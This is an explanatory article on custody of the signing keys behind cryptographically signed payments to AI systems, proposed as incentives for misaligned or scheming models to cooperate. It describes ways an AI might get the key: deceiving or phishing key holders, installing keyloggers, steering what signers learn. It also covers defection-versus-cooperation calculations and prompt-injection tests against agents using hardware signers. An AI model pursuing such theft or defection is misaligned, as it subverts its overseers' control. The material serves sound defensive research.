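# Key custody and threshold signing for payments that only humans can issue to AI systems

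## Why a payment to an AI system would carry a human signature

A signed payment is a record that grants an AI system a stated reward and carries a digital signature, a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret signing key can compute. The idea comes from AI safety research, where several groups have proposed paying AI systems to give them a reason to cooperate with people. A reward gives no such reason to a system that can make the reward for itself. Signatures are the usual way to stop outsiders from counterfeiting a digital record, but their protection depends on the signing key. A scheme of signed payments can therefore be no more secure than the custody of that key, which involves devices, the people who control them, and the procedure that shows those people what they are about to sign.

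In a scheme where only humans can issue payments to AI systems, the issuer is the group of humans entitled to sign payments, and the payee is the AI system. No AI developer appears to run such a scheme at scale. Most of what people know about guarding signing keys comes from cryptography and from cryptocurrency companies and internet infrastructure operators, which guard keys for other reasons.

### The case for paying AI systems

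Developers may fail to train AI systems to pursue the goals they intend. A misaligned system, one with other goals, gains little by revealing them, because its developer would then retrain it or shut it down. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered systems that might win a conflict with humanity but could not be sure of winning. He argued that whether such a system attacks depends on what it expects to get from cooperating, compared with fighting and winning or fighting and losing. He suggested building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that bring the rewards of cooperating closer to those of winning.

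*Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a deal of this kind in detail. A schemer is a misaligned AI system that acts strategically and hides what it is doing. An early schemer has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future and can expect more capable successors to replace it. Under the proposal, the developer would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for the system's interests. In return, the system would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security holes it knows about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had the tools to judge whether the system had kept its side of the deal. The proposal uses a foundation because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot sue over a broken contract.

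The payment needed to secure an AI system's cooperation could be small. In the main example of *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, an AI system values a wealth of w dollars at u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), so each extra dollar matters less than the one before and no fortune is worth more than 1. Rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing vast wealth, worth almost exactly 1, and otherwise brings nothing, so its expected value is about 0.5. The system thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will really pay a promised sum x, so cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 when x is above 100 × ln 51, so an offer of $394 is enough. Paid as a wage, with future money discounted at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. A system that valued wealth in proportion to its size, with the same doubts about being paid, would require 98% of the universe.

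In this example, the probabilities matter more than the amount offered. If the system put the chance of payment at 50% or lower, no offer would be large enough, because u never exceeds 1. AI systems also have reason to doubt that they would be paid. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests and that developers control much of what the systems see and believe. Redwood Research likewise treats credible commitment as the central bottleneck.

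There is also little evidence so far that payment changes how AI systems behave. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a 2026 article on these proposals, describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do. In one version, they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than simply offering to pass its objections on to Fish. Whether a model "wants" anything in the human sense is a separate question. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, told Transformer that it is enough if AI systems act as though they can make deals.

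*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying AI systems in real resources, such as money or computing time, and argues against "points", a score that humans control. Points would cost nothing, but a system trained to care about them might also care about something else, such as paperclips, and might gamble everything on that. Money is useful for nearly any goal, so a system's attitude to money is harder to separate from the goals the money would serve.

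A signed payment can be an order to a bank or a foundation to release money, or it can be a point, a record that the AI system values for its own sake. A counterfeit order still has to get past the people who would honour it, who may notice and refuse. Nobody has to honour a point, so a counterfeit that passes the check is worth as much to the system as a genuine one. Preventing forgery therefore depends far more on custody of the key when the payment is a point, and the idea of an unforgeable reward began with payments of this kind.

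### Reward tokens

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a reward in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage on "incentive methods", and credited the idea to Shulman. Before building the AI system, its makers generate a supply of secret numbers, which Bostrom calls cryptographic reward tokens. They design the system to value receiving these tokens as an end in itself. They store the tokens securely and can destroy them quickly if the system tries to seize them. As long as the system cooperates, they hand out the tokens at a steady rate. Bostrom also proposes a schedule of values that makes the next token count for far more than all later ones. John Danaher, summarizing the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, remarked that the tokens would be pretty meaningless to people.

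Each token is the key to a cipher. Bostrom doesn't specify how the system would check a token, but a natural way would be to give it a set of encrypted texts and let it recognise a token as valid if it decrypts one of them. Guessing a token would then be hopeless, because a random 256-bit number has about 10^77 possible values.

An AI system able to modify itself could alter its own memory so that it believed it had received every token there is, a kind of shortcut researchers call wireheading. If the system valued that belief, secret numbers in a vault would make no difference to it. Bostrom answers in a note that the system must want the tokens themselves, because then a false belief gets it nothing it wants. In the same way, parents who want their child to be safe would turn down a pill that only made them feel sure of it.

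This would require designers to install one exact goal, but according to *Risk-Averse AIs*, current training methods don't give such fine control over a system's preferences. A developer who could reliably make a system want the tokens, and nothing that conflicts with them, would already have solved a good part of the problem that the tokens are supposed to manage. The idea looks more useful if training happens to give a model some desire for reward that is easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes looking for such preferences, especially ones related to reward, and satisfying them.

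The IEET summary also covers Bostrom's own doubts. The AI system may not trust the humans who administer the tokens, because they could change their minds or become incapacitated, and it may take dangerous precautions against either. The humans may be unable to tell whether the system's work is in their interest. Bostrom added that a system already free to act in the world might find it very easy to take over a reward mechanism run by people.

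### How a digital signature works

Digital signatures replace the stock of secret numbers with a single secret. A signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a signing key, which the owner keeps secret, and a verification key, which the owner publishes. Signing takes the signing key and a message and produces a signature. Verification takes the verification key, the message and the signature, and checks whether the signature is valid. In a payment scheme, the message is the payment record.

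In a toy version of RSA, a scheme from the 1970s, the verification key is the pair (3, 33) and the signing key is the number 7. To sign the message 4, the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message, so the signature is valid. Anyone who sees that 33 is 3 × 11 can easily work out the secret 7. Real keys replace 33 with the product of two large primes, a number of 600 digits or more, which is too long for any published method to factor on ordinary computers.

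The toy has another weakness, which larger numbers would not fix. The signature on the message 2 is 29. Squaring 29 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the valid signature on 4. Someone who has seen the owner sign 2 can therefore produce a signature on 4 without learning the secret. Practical schemes prevent this by first scrambling the message with a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length and removes the arithmetic relations between messages.

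Tricks like this are the reason why cryptographers define security by what an attacker can achieve, whatever the method. The standard definition goes back to Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest in the 1980s and takes the form of a game between an attacker and a referee:

1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the verification key.
2. The attacker sends the referee any messages it likes, one after another, and receives a valid signature on each. It may choose every message in the light of the earlier answers.
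3. The attacker outputs one message and one signature. It wins if the signature is valid and the message is not among those it sent in step 2.

Q is the set of messages from step 2, and (m, s) is the final output. The scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has a negligible probability (too small to matter in practice) of outputting a valid signature s on a message m that is not in Q. The toy scheme is forgeable because an attacker can ask for a signature on 2 and then output 4 with the signature 16, which is valid even though 4 is not in Q.

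The definition lets the attacker pick the messages to be signed, which roughly matches the position of an AI system receiving payments. The system would collect many genuine signatures, and it could influence what the records contain by choosing which tasks to do or asking for certain rewards. The definition guarantees that none of this helps it compute a signature on a record that the issuer never signed.

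### One key in place of a stock of tokens

With a signing key, the issuer no longer has to decide in advance how many rewards there will ever be. It can make a payment at any time and state the payee, the amount and the reason in each one. A token contains none of this information because it is just a number, and anyone who learns that number has the token.

Theft of a signing key is much worse than theft of tokens. The issuer can limit the loss of tokens by spreading them over several vaults, but a thief who copies a signing key can write payments of any size for as long as anyone accepts the matching verification key. The issuer may not notice the theft, since the original key is still in place. Burning half the tokens halves the remaining rewards, so the threat of destruction can be graduated, but destroying the only copy of a signing key ends all payments, including those the issuer still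 wants to make.

A person can hand over a token on a slip of paper, but they need a machine to produce a secure signature because nobody can compute one in their head. The person who approves the payment therefore relies on that machine to sign the record they have in mind.

Signatures also help the payee, because an AI system that holds the right verification key can tell the issuer's genuine offers from the fake ones it meets in tests. Transformer mentions a related proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, under which developers would put a credible "honest" tag on real scenarios and real offers. A signature could serve as that tag, with two limits. A developer who controls what the system sees can show it a false verification key, and signing a promise does not guarantee that the issuer will keep it.

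### What a valid signature leaves open

In step 2 of the game, the referee signs every message the attacker sends, even a record granting the attacker a million units of reward. That signature does not count as a win, because the attacker wins only with a signature on a message it never sent to the referee. The attacker sees the verification key and a list of signatures, but has no access to the computer that signs, the building around it or the people inside.

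The mathematical guarantee depends on the signing key staying secret and the signer meaning what is signed, neither of which the security proof covers. If the signature scheme is secure, a valid signature proves that somebody used the key on this particular record, but not that the issuer decided to make the payment.

A forgery is a valid signature made without the signing key, on a payment the issuer never signed. The definition rules this out as long as the algorithm remains unbroken. An unauthorised payment is signed with the real key, but the issuer did not decide to make it. For instance, a thief may have copied the key, or a screen may have shown the signer one record while the device signed another. The definition does not protect against this. Someone who only runs the verification procedure cannot tell a forgery from an unauthorised payment.

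An AI system that values valid payments has no reason to prefer authorised ones. Its designers could try to make it value only payments that humans truly decided to make, but whether a human truly decided something is hard to specify and check. Cryptography was appealing because it replaced that fact with a signature, a number that can be checked. The signature can stand in for the decision only if the people and devices that control the key ensure that it signs only payments humans have decided to make.

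### The people with the key

A participant on the discussion forum LessWrong described this problem in November 2013, in a thread he presented as a harder version of the "AI box" experiment, in which an AI system tries to talk a human into letting it out of confinement. In his version, the system is already free to act in the world. It maximises reward, like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, and the rewards carry cryptographic signatures. He wrote that the weak point would then be the people who controlled the private key, his term for the signing key. The system would have to get them to hand it over, but it could not tempt them with an end to human suffering, because it could already bring that about and would earn rewards for doing so.

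Other participants suggested torture, or confusing a key holder and then phishing for the key. The original poster thought open attacks would be risky for the system, because until it has the key, humans can cut off its rewards. A quieter plan in the thread was to control what the key holders hear about the system and then install software that records their keystrokes.

One commenter rejected the premise that only humans could issue the payments. The commenter argued that people must physically do something to reward the AI system, so the system only has to work out what that is and do it too. If people press a big red button, the system can get rid of them and put a paperweight on the button, however strong the cryptography behind it. In the commenter's view, signatures would help only if a human could do the calculation silently in their head, which no human can do.

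The poster answered that the machine that produces the rewards need not contain the key. Several people could each hold a piece of it through secret sharing, and nobody would have to assemble the whole key in one place. The scheme did not have to be perfect, as long as the system expected to gain less from an attack than from obedience. The commenter objected that in a world full of the system's sensors, every keystroke and spoken word would be visible, and the only secrets left would be the ones in people's heads. The poster replied that this assumed too much, and that a system able to hide sensors in the most secure places could just as well put implants in the key holders' brains.

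If a device stores the key and signs whenever someone presses a button, an AI system could get a signature by imitating the press. If signing also requires a secret that the device does not contain, the system has to obtain that secret. Dividing the key among several people makes this harder, because the system must then succeed against all the people it needs and their devices, in different places, before any of them raises the alarm. Dronic (2017), in *A path to AI*, took this idea much further and imagined an AI system that needs a stream of keys held by a very large number of people, most of them offline and some on paper, so that it would have to break into millions of stores at once. The paper is a sketch and does not analyze how such an attack would go.

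Dividing the key protects much less against the first step of the quiet plan. Suppose the AI system controls what all the key holders learn about its work, so that they hear only of its successes and not of the damage. They can then read the payment record correctly, agree that the system has earned the payment, and willingly sign, each with their own piece of the key. Bostrom's worry that people may be unable to judge the system's work applies here again, and adding signers helps only if some of them have another way of finding out what the system did.

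## What a signed payment contains and when forging it would pay

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in the access controls of its developer's computers and writes a report. The issuer's reviewers read the report, confirm the flaw and decide to pay the system 50 units. A clerk enters the decision in a payment record, and a program adds a hash of the report. The signers compare the record with the decision, and a device computes the signature. The system receives the signed payment, and a person or program checks and accepts it. Someone could still misuse the payment after it is signed, so the record needs a field to guard against each misuse the issuer can foresee.

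| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | AI payments, version 1 | Passing off a signature made for another purpose |
| Payee | System A-7 and its own verification key | Redirection to someone else |
| Amount | 50 units | Inflation |
| Serial number | 1042 | Replay, or using one payment twice |
| Expiry | 10 March 2027 | Late use |
| Reason | Reported a flaw in access controls | Payments that no auditor can explain |
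| Hash of the work | 64 digits computed from the report | Swapping in different work |
| Signature | A number computed from all the fields above | Any change to the record |

The signature covers all the fields together, so changing the amount to 5,000 or the payee to another system makes it invalid. The signer and the verifier must agree on the exact bytes, including the order of the fields and the spaces between them. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a protocol for recording that a human authorised a task carried out by AI agents, converts every record to one standard layout before signing. The scheme label stops anyone from reusing a signature in a different application, like the "domain separators" that *AESP* (Wang, 2026) adopts from an Ethereum standard.

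In a replay, the payee presents the same payment again, unchanged, and the signature is still valid. Under the standard security definition, this isn't a forgery, because the issuer did sign that message. A serial number helps only if the verifier keeps a list of the numbers it has accepted and refuses repeats.

If a thousand running copies of an AI system share one identity and each keeps its own list of redeemed payments, a single payment can reward all of them. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying each copy separately, since a copy may not care about money that goes to the others. The payee field would then have to name one copy, which would need its own key. To confirm that the right copy is presenting the payment, the verifier can send it a random string to sign. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose this test in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed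 AI agents* for AI agents that hold signed permissions.

If payments had no expiry date, a system could save them up and present them after it had stopped cooperating. Checking the expiry date requires a clock that the payee cannot set. HDP records expire after 24 hours by default, which is too short for work that people can judge only years later. For such work, the issuer could sign a record with a distant expiry date and an earliest date of use.

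The hash ties the payment to one exact text, because changing even a comma in the report produces a different hash. This stops a system from showing the reviewers one report and filing another, but it doesn't show that the report was good.

### Similar records for AI agents that spend

Payment companies have recently designed records much like this one to control what an AI agent spends on a person's behalf. *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google contributed its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, links a customer's identity, instructions and the agent's action in one tamper-resistant record for use in disputes.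 EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. None of these pays an AI system, but they address a similar problem, which is how to decide whether a human authorised a record when the software presenting it may be compromised.

Under AP2, the merchant signs a description of the purchase, and the customer signs a "mandate" containing a hash of that description. The merchant recomputes the hash before completing the sale. A customer who will be absent can instead sign an open mandate, which sets limits on the purchase and names the agent's key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. It also has two requirements that an issuer of signed payments would want. No language model may run the screen on which the customer approves a mandate, and all checks must run in ordinary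 deterministic code.

AP2's rule against reuse is less suitable here. It forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the previous one. This relies on the agent following the rule, even though the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. An issuer would do better to have the verifier check for reuse against its list of serial numbers.

These fields are reliable only while the issuer has sole control of the key. Dalugoda excludes attackers who hold the private key, calling its theft "an operational security problem, not a protocol problem". A thief with the key can fill in every field correctly, with a fresh serial number and a plausible reason.

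### Who checks the signature

What such a thief gains depends on who checks the signature. If the payment is a point, the AI system checks it itself. A system that stole the key could immediately grant itself every reward it is able to value, without needing anything more from the issuer. Nobody else could impose a limit, because a limit on points works only if the system's own goal includes it. An outsider who stole the key would instead gain influence over the system. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI system would probably trust its developer's offers more than a stranger's, so the stranger could not outbid the developer even with a much larger sum. If the stranger had the key, the developer would lose this advantage, because the stranger's payments would look exactly like the issuer's.

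A signed payment can also be a voucher that a foundation or a computing company redeems for money or computing time. A thief then gets only what the redeemer hands over before somebody objects. The redeemer can keep the list of serial numbers, question a suspicious claim and call the issuer. But the payee then depends on two organisations, either of which might refuse a genuine payment or go bankrupt.

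The third possibility is a ledger, such as a blockchain, that moves funds automatically when a valid signature arrives. A thief could empty the account in one transaction, and there may be no one who can reverse it. But the loss can't exceed the balance, so the issuer can limit it by keeping the balance small and topping it up. A ledger also lets the payee see that the money exists, which makes a promise to pay easier to believe.

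### Caps, delays and a public log

With vouchers and ledgers, the issuer can limit the damage in advance by capping daily payments and delaying each one. A thief with the key to a $1 million fund without limits can take all of it. With a cap of $2,000 a day, a theft that the issuer stops after ten days costs about $20,000. If every payment also waits three days before any money moves, the last three days' payments never go out and the loss falls to about $14,000. The loss is at most C × (T − D), or zero if T is no larger than D, where C is the daily cap, T is the number of days until someone stops the payments and D is the delay in days.

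A public log of every payment makes T smaller. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later hashes. If the verifier refuses any payment missing from the log, a thief has to publish the theft to profit from it. This works only if people compare the log with what the issuer decided and independent organisations keep copies. HDP chains its entries this way, but in its current version the issuer's key signs all of them, so anyone who stole that key could rebuild the whole chain.

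Publishing hashes slightly reduces privacy, because an outsider can hash guesses at a short report until one matches. AP2 prevents the same attack on shopping baskets by requiring a random element in the merchant's signature, which is part of the hashed text.

A cap doesn't limit a thief who can raise it, so the key that signs payments must not be able to change the cap. Wang's AESP puts an agent's spending requests through eight checks, including a limit per transaction, a total budget, a list of approved recipients and a human review of the first payment to anyone new. Raising a limit requires the owner's biometric confirmation. Wang's untested hypothesis is that the checks will block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or delaying no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Wang states that the design's guarantee is void if the agent can bypass the checks by calling the signing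 functions directly.

Delays also work only if the verifier consults someone before it accepts a payment. Subramanian and Sengupta note that if the recipient of a signed permission can check it entirely offline, cancelling it is extremely hard or even impossible. They accept the extra time an online check takes. This weakness is worst for points, because nobody can take the reward back once an AI system holds a valid record that it values.

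### Bostrom's arithmetic

Whether an AI system would try to steal the key depends on what it expects to receive if it waits for its payments. Bostrom illustrated this with reward tokens, and the same calculation applies to signed payments.

Bostrom gives the system a bounded utility function with a maximum of 1. The first token provides 99% of the maximum, the second provides 99% of what remains, and so on. After n tokens the system's utility is 1 − 0.01^n, which gives 0.99, then 0.9999, then 0.999999. He assumes that the system's risk of losing the next token is less than 1% if it cooperates and at least 2% if it defects.

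If losing a token ends the stream, the next token alone makes cooperation worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Defection is worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, even if success would bring the system every token there is, so cooperation is better by at least 0.0001. A cooperating system can also expect later tokens, each adding 0.0099 times as much as the one before. Including them raises the value of cooperation to 0.9801 / (1 − 0.0099), or about 0.9899, and the margin to about 0.01.

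The result depends on the issuer actually stopping payments after a failed theft. If the issuer kept paying, a patient system whose theft failed would only have to wait a little longer for its 99%.

Now suppose that a cooperating system has a 3% risk of losing the next token because the humans sometimes fail to pay. The next token makes cooperation worth 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603, and all the later tokens raise this only to about 0.970. Stealing the key is still worth up to 0.98, since a thief no longer needs the humans to pay, so the system would steal it. But cooperation remains slightly better than secretly doing bad work, because a system that does so still relies on the issuer for its tokens. Adding a 3% chance of non-payment to Bostrom's original risks lowers both values, to 0.9507 for cooperation and 0.9506 for defection.

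These margins are thin because Bostrom's example allows for an attack that succeeds 98% of the time. If good custody reduced that to 50%, defection would be worth at most 0.5, and even an issuer that failed to pay 3% of the time would be safe by a wide margin. When one payment provides almost everything the system can want, the decision depends on the chance that the issuer pays and the chance that the theft succeeds. Custody affects both, because an extra signer makes theft harder but makes the issuer less reliable if that signer is ill when a payment is due.

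*Risk-Averse AIs* reaches nearly the same condition for money, with the same mathematics. On the curve in its main example, 1 − e^(−0.01w), the first $461 provides 99% of the maximum, the next $461 provides 99% of the remainder, and so on. Bostrom's schedule is this curve with a token in place of each $461.

### Doubts about the issuer

A difference of two percentage points in the issuer's reliability was enough to reverse the result. The humans might change their minds, become incapacitated, demand more than they had at first, or fail to notice that the system had done its part. Bostrom concluded that these risks together could exceed the risk of trying to seize the rewards.

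In an essay on controlling the options open to AI systems, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the issuer must ensure that cooperation will bring the reward and give the system enough evidence of this. He is more optimistic about rewards that a developer can deliver soon and on its own premises than about promises for a distant future. He also argues that a capable system will be good at finding out the truth, which helps an issuer that intends to pay. He suggests reserving one channel only for honest offers, so a key used to mark offers as honest must never sign a fake offer in a test.

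A public payment log would also help here, because it would show which promises the issuer has kept. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that small payments let an issuer build up a long record cheaply. But a thousand prompt payments of $5 are weak evidence that the issuer will make a payment due in twenty years, when it may no longer exist. The paper lists radical changes in society as a reason for AI systems to doubt promises about the more distant future.

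Bostrom's other worry was that people may misjudge the system's work. Carlsmith proposes paying first for things that people can verify, such as a report of misbehaviour that comes with independent evidence. For work that is harder to judge, *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests auditing a sample in detail, having a second AI system argue against the first one's work, or delaying payment until people understand the work better. In its main example, the $394 offer would have to rise to about $633 if payment came five years later. The hash in the payment record lets later judges confirm that they are examining the original work.

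The paper's condition for these methods is demanding. The system must think it is more likely to be paid for good work than either to rebel successfully or to be paid for bad work. Delay helps only if the later judges are better and the system believes they will be.

### Systems that would gamble

These calculations all assume that the AI system's utility has a ceiling. Bostrom warned that a system without one might take extreme risks for a small chance of controlling a large share of the universe, and no modest payment would outweigh that chance. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a task that would lower a system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A system with the utility curve described above would do the task for $1.99, whereas one that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would want almost 2% of the universe.

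Forethought's reply is to train AI systems to be risk-averse. The developer would offer a system many choices between gambles, reward the choices that fit the desired curve, run the chosen gamble and let the system spend its winnings. With the curve above, the system should choose an even chance of $10 over a certain $4, but a certain $40 over an even chance of $100. The developer can always calculate the right choice, which is rarely possible when rewarding honesty or good judgement.

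The training wouldn't have to be exact. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse than intended would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a fair price for a very capable system's work. The paper also argues that a system would have no obvious reason to abandon such preferences on reflection, because they are consistent and don't change when it faces the same gamble many times.

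A habit learned from gambles over a few hundred dollars might not hold when the prize is control of the world. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, early experiments on language models found that it carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes. Nobody can safely run the decisive test, which would give a system a real opportunity to take over. Carlsmith and Forethought expect payment to work best on systems that are not yet powerful enough to be confident they could take over.

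Bostrom mentions a stranger reason why a system satisfied by a few tokens might be cautious. It might suspect that it was in a computer simulation whose makers rewarded cooperation, and since it wanted so little, a reward there would be worth as much to it as one in the real world. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would largely ignore this possibility, because it could make far more of them if its world was real.

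Too much aversion to risk can also lead an AI to steal, which matters for the security of the signing key. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a system that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With the curve above, cooperating is worth 0.50 and stealing 0.09. If the system were ten times more averse to risk, stealing would be worth 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so it would take the $10. A cap on payments wouldn't deter such a system, because it prefers a small theft that is almost certain to succeed. The issuer would have to make even small thefts likely to fail.

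## Keeping the signing key inside hardware

An ordinary computer is a poor place to keep a signing key because it has to load the key into memory to sign a payment, and any program with enough privileges can copy it from there without leaving a trace. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reviews software methods of storing AI agents' keys, from plain files to dedicated vaults, and concludes that all of them expose the raw key in memory at some point. It cites an agent framework that lost its private keys in under five minutes in early 2026 because of a malicious email.

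A hardware security module (HSM) avoids this by doing the signing itself, so the key never enters the computer. Most HSMs are cards inside a server or boxes in a rack. Security tokens, such as smart cards and USB keys, work similarly but are smaller and cheaper. They usually belong to one person.

### How an HSM makes, uses and protects a key

The issuer first has the HSM generate a key pair. The device draws random bits from a physical source such as electrical noise, computes both keys and releases only the verification key. Importing a signing key made elsewhere could leave a copy outside the device. The issuer marks the signing key as non-exportable, and from then on outside programs refer to it by a handle, a number that identifies the key without revealing anything about it.

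An operator then logs in with a PIN, a smart card or both. Administrators can create and delete keys and update the firmware, the device's built-in software, while ordinary users can only request signatures. Logging in opens a session, which can stay open for days if a program needs signatures when nobody is there.

To get a payment of 50 units signed, the computer sends the HSM the key's handle and, in most setups, a hash of the payment record. The HSM computes the signature and sends it back. An HSM that receives only the hash can't check whether the record grants 50 units or 5,000.

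Drilling into the case of a well-protected HSM breaks a mesh of fine wires, which makes the device erase its keys. Some models also react to unusual temperatures or voltages. A battery keeps the sensors working without mains power, so moving the device carelessly or letting the battery run flat can also erase the keys.

The issuer needs a backup of its signing key, because a fault in the hardware security module (HSM) could otherwise lock it out of the key permanently. The HSM encrypts the signing key with a second key, the wrapping key, and exports the encrypted file. Only a compatible device that has the wrapping key can restore the signing key. Issuers can divide the wrapping key among several smart cards and store them in different places. A thief who collected the encrypted file, enough of the cards and a compatible device could build a working copy of the HSM, so the cards need as much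 protection as the HSM.

### What FIPS 140-3 validation covers

Buyers usually judge an HSM by whether it meets FIPS 140-3, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), accredited independent laboratories test manufacturers' devices, and a joint US and Canadian programme validates the results. The tests cover eleven areas, including interfaces, operator authentication, firmware, physical security, self-tests and key handling.

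The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection, and level 2 requires seals or coatings that show signs of tampering. At level 3, the device must erase its keys when someone opens the cover, and operators must identify themselves individually. Level 4 extends the protection to the whole enclosure and adds protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. The main change in the 2019 version was new requirements on non-invasive attacks, in which someone measures a device's power use or radiation from outside. Another of the eleven areas, "mitigation of other attacks", includes attacks for which no testable requirements exist yet, according to the security consultancy atsec (2019).

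NIST warns that conformance isn't enough to make a device secure, and leaves the operator to decide whether the protection is sufficient. A validation covers particular hardware and firmware, but not the computer that sends requests to the device or the people who decide what to sign.

Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* says that validations under the older FIPS 140-2 moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, and that NIST tells agencies not to use that list for purchases. An issuer buying an HSM now should look for a FIPS 140-3 validation and ask whether a firmware update could add new signature algorithms.

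According to NIST, the main goal of a secure design is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. An issuer of money can estimate that gain from the account balance and the daily cap, but an issuer of points can't, because an AI system that valued points above everything else might give up almost anything to get the key.

### Whoever can ask gets a signature

An HSM prevents the key from being copied but not from being misused. A hacker or an AI system that takes over a computer with an open session can get the HSM to sign forged payment records. The attacker never obtains the key, so disconnecting the computer ends their access, whereas a stolen copy of the key would keep working. Payments signed before the disconnection remain valid.

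Security researchers call this a confused-deputy problem. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

Sambrook and Sovio, who work on hardware security at Huawei, studied the problem in August 2026 for AI agents that use an HSM to sign documents and code. A web page or email can contain instructions that an agent follows as if they came from its user. Their design therefore treats the agent as untrusted and puts four layers of software between it and the HSM:

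1. Only registered agents can connect.
2. Each conversation gets a short encrypted session that includes the user's original request and a limit on the number of signatures.
3. Fixed rules check which actions the user allowed. If the user approved an exact document beforehand, the software has stored its hash and rejects anything else.
4. A second language model judges whether the signing request still fits what the user originally asked for.

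The HSM is the fifth layer. If nobody approved an exact document in advance, the software holds the request until a person confirms it.

The researchers tested this on AI models that tend to follow planted instructions. The table gives the number of successful attacks, summed across two or three models.

| Attack | Protection | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the wrong document signed, with the key already in hardware | Hash stored in advance | 18 of 108 | 0 of 108 |
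| Read the key from a file | Key moved into hardware | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Get the wrong document signed when no hash is stored | Request waits for a person | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Swap in a document with an unrelated name | Second language model | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Swap in a document with a plausible name | Second language model | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

The first two rows make up the paper's main result, a fall from 18.1% to 0% over 144 trials. They also show that hardware alone stopped all theft of the key, but one in six attempts to misuse the key still succeeded. The second language model failed when the attacker chose a believable file name, such as a "final approved" version of the expected contract. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the guarantee depends only on asking a person whenever nobody has committed to a document in advance, and never on this model.

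Their tests show that the software stops and asks that person for approval, but not that the person would refuse the right requests. In the third row, nobody was on duty, so the requests timed out and the researchers counted them as blocked. In the trials with legitimate requests, a program approved them automatically. The prototype also doesn't limit how many requests it sends to the operator, and the researchers acknowledge that a flood of them could wear people down until they approve without looking.

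An issuer could use the stored hash for signed payments. Once the reviewers have decided on 50 units, someone would store a hash of that decision's record, so a compromised program could no longer change the amount on the way to the HSM. But Sambrook and Sovio's rule is to commit before anyone reads material that an attacker could have written. An issuer that pays for work can't do this, because the reviewers have to read the payee's report before they decide. The payee may therefore have influenced the reviewers before the hash is stored.

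The design also assumes that nobody has taken over the operating system under the four software layers. An attacker who controlled it could bypass the layers and send requests straight to the HSM. Some HSMs can run custom programs inside the protected case, and an issuer could use such a program to read the whole record, keep the serial numbers and enforce the daily cap. The program would need its own review, because the laboratory tested the original device without it.

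### Approval by a named person

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) also proposes keeping the agent's keys in hardware, but requires a person to give approval by signing. The person first uses a passkey, a signing key usually kept in a phone or security token, to sign a mandate. The mandate lists the services and actions open to the agent and sets an expiry date. If an action is on the mandate's high-risk list, the system sends a summary to the person's device, and the person uses the passkey to sign a hash of that exact action. The service that receives the request checks both the agent's signature and the person's approval.

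If a hacker takes over the agent's computer, it matters whether the recipient can check the person's approval. In Sambrook and Sovio's design, the approval is a command to the software in front of the HSM, and the recipient sees only the final signature. In Ganesan's design, the recipient would refuse a high-risk action that lacked the person's own signature, which the hacker can't produce without that person's passkey. A redeemer of signed payments could likewise require an approval signature on each large payment from a device with no connection to the issuer's HSM.

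The approver still has to trust the summary. A passkey signs a hash, so if the software that prepares the summary is compromised, the person could read about one action and approve another.

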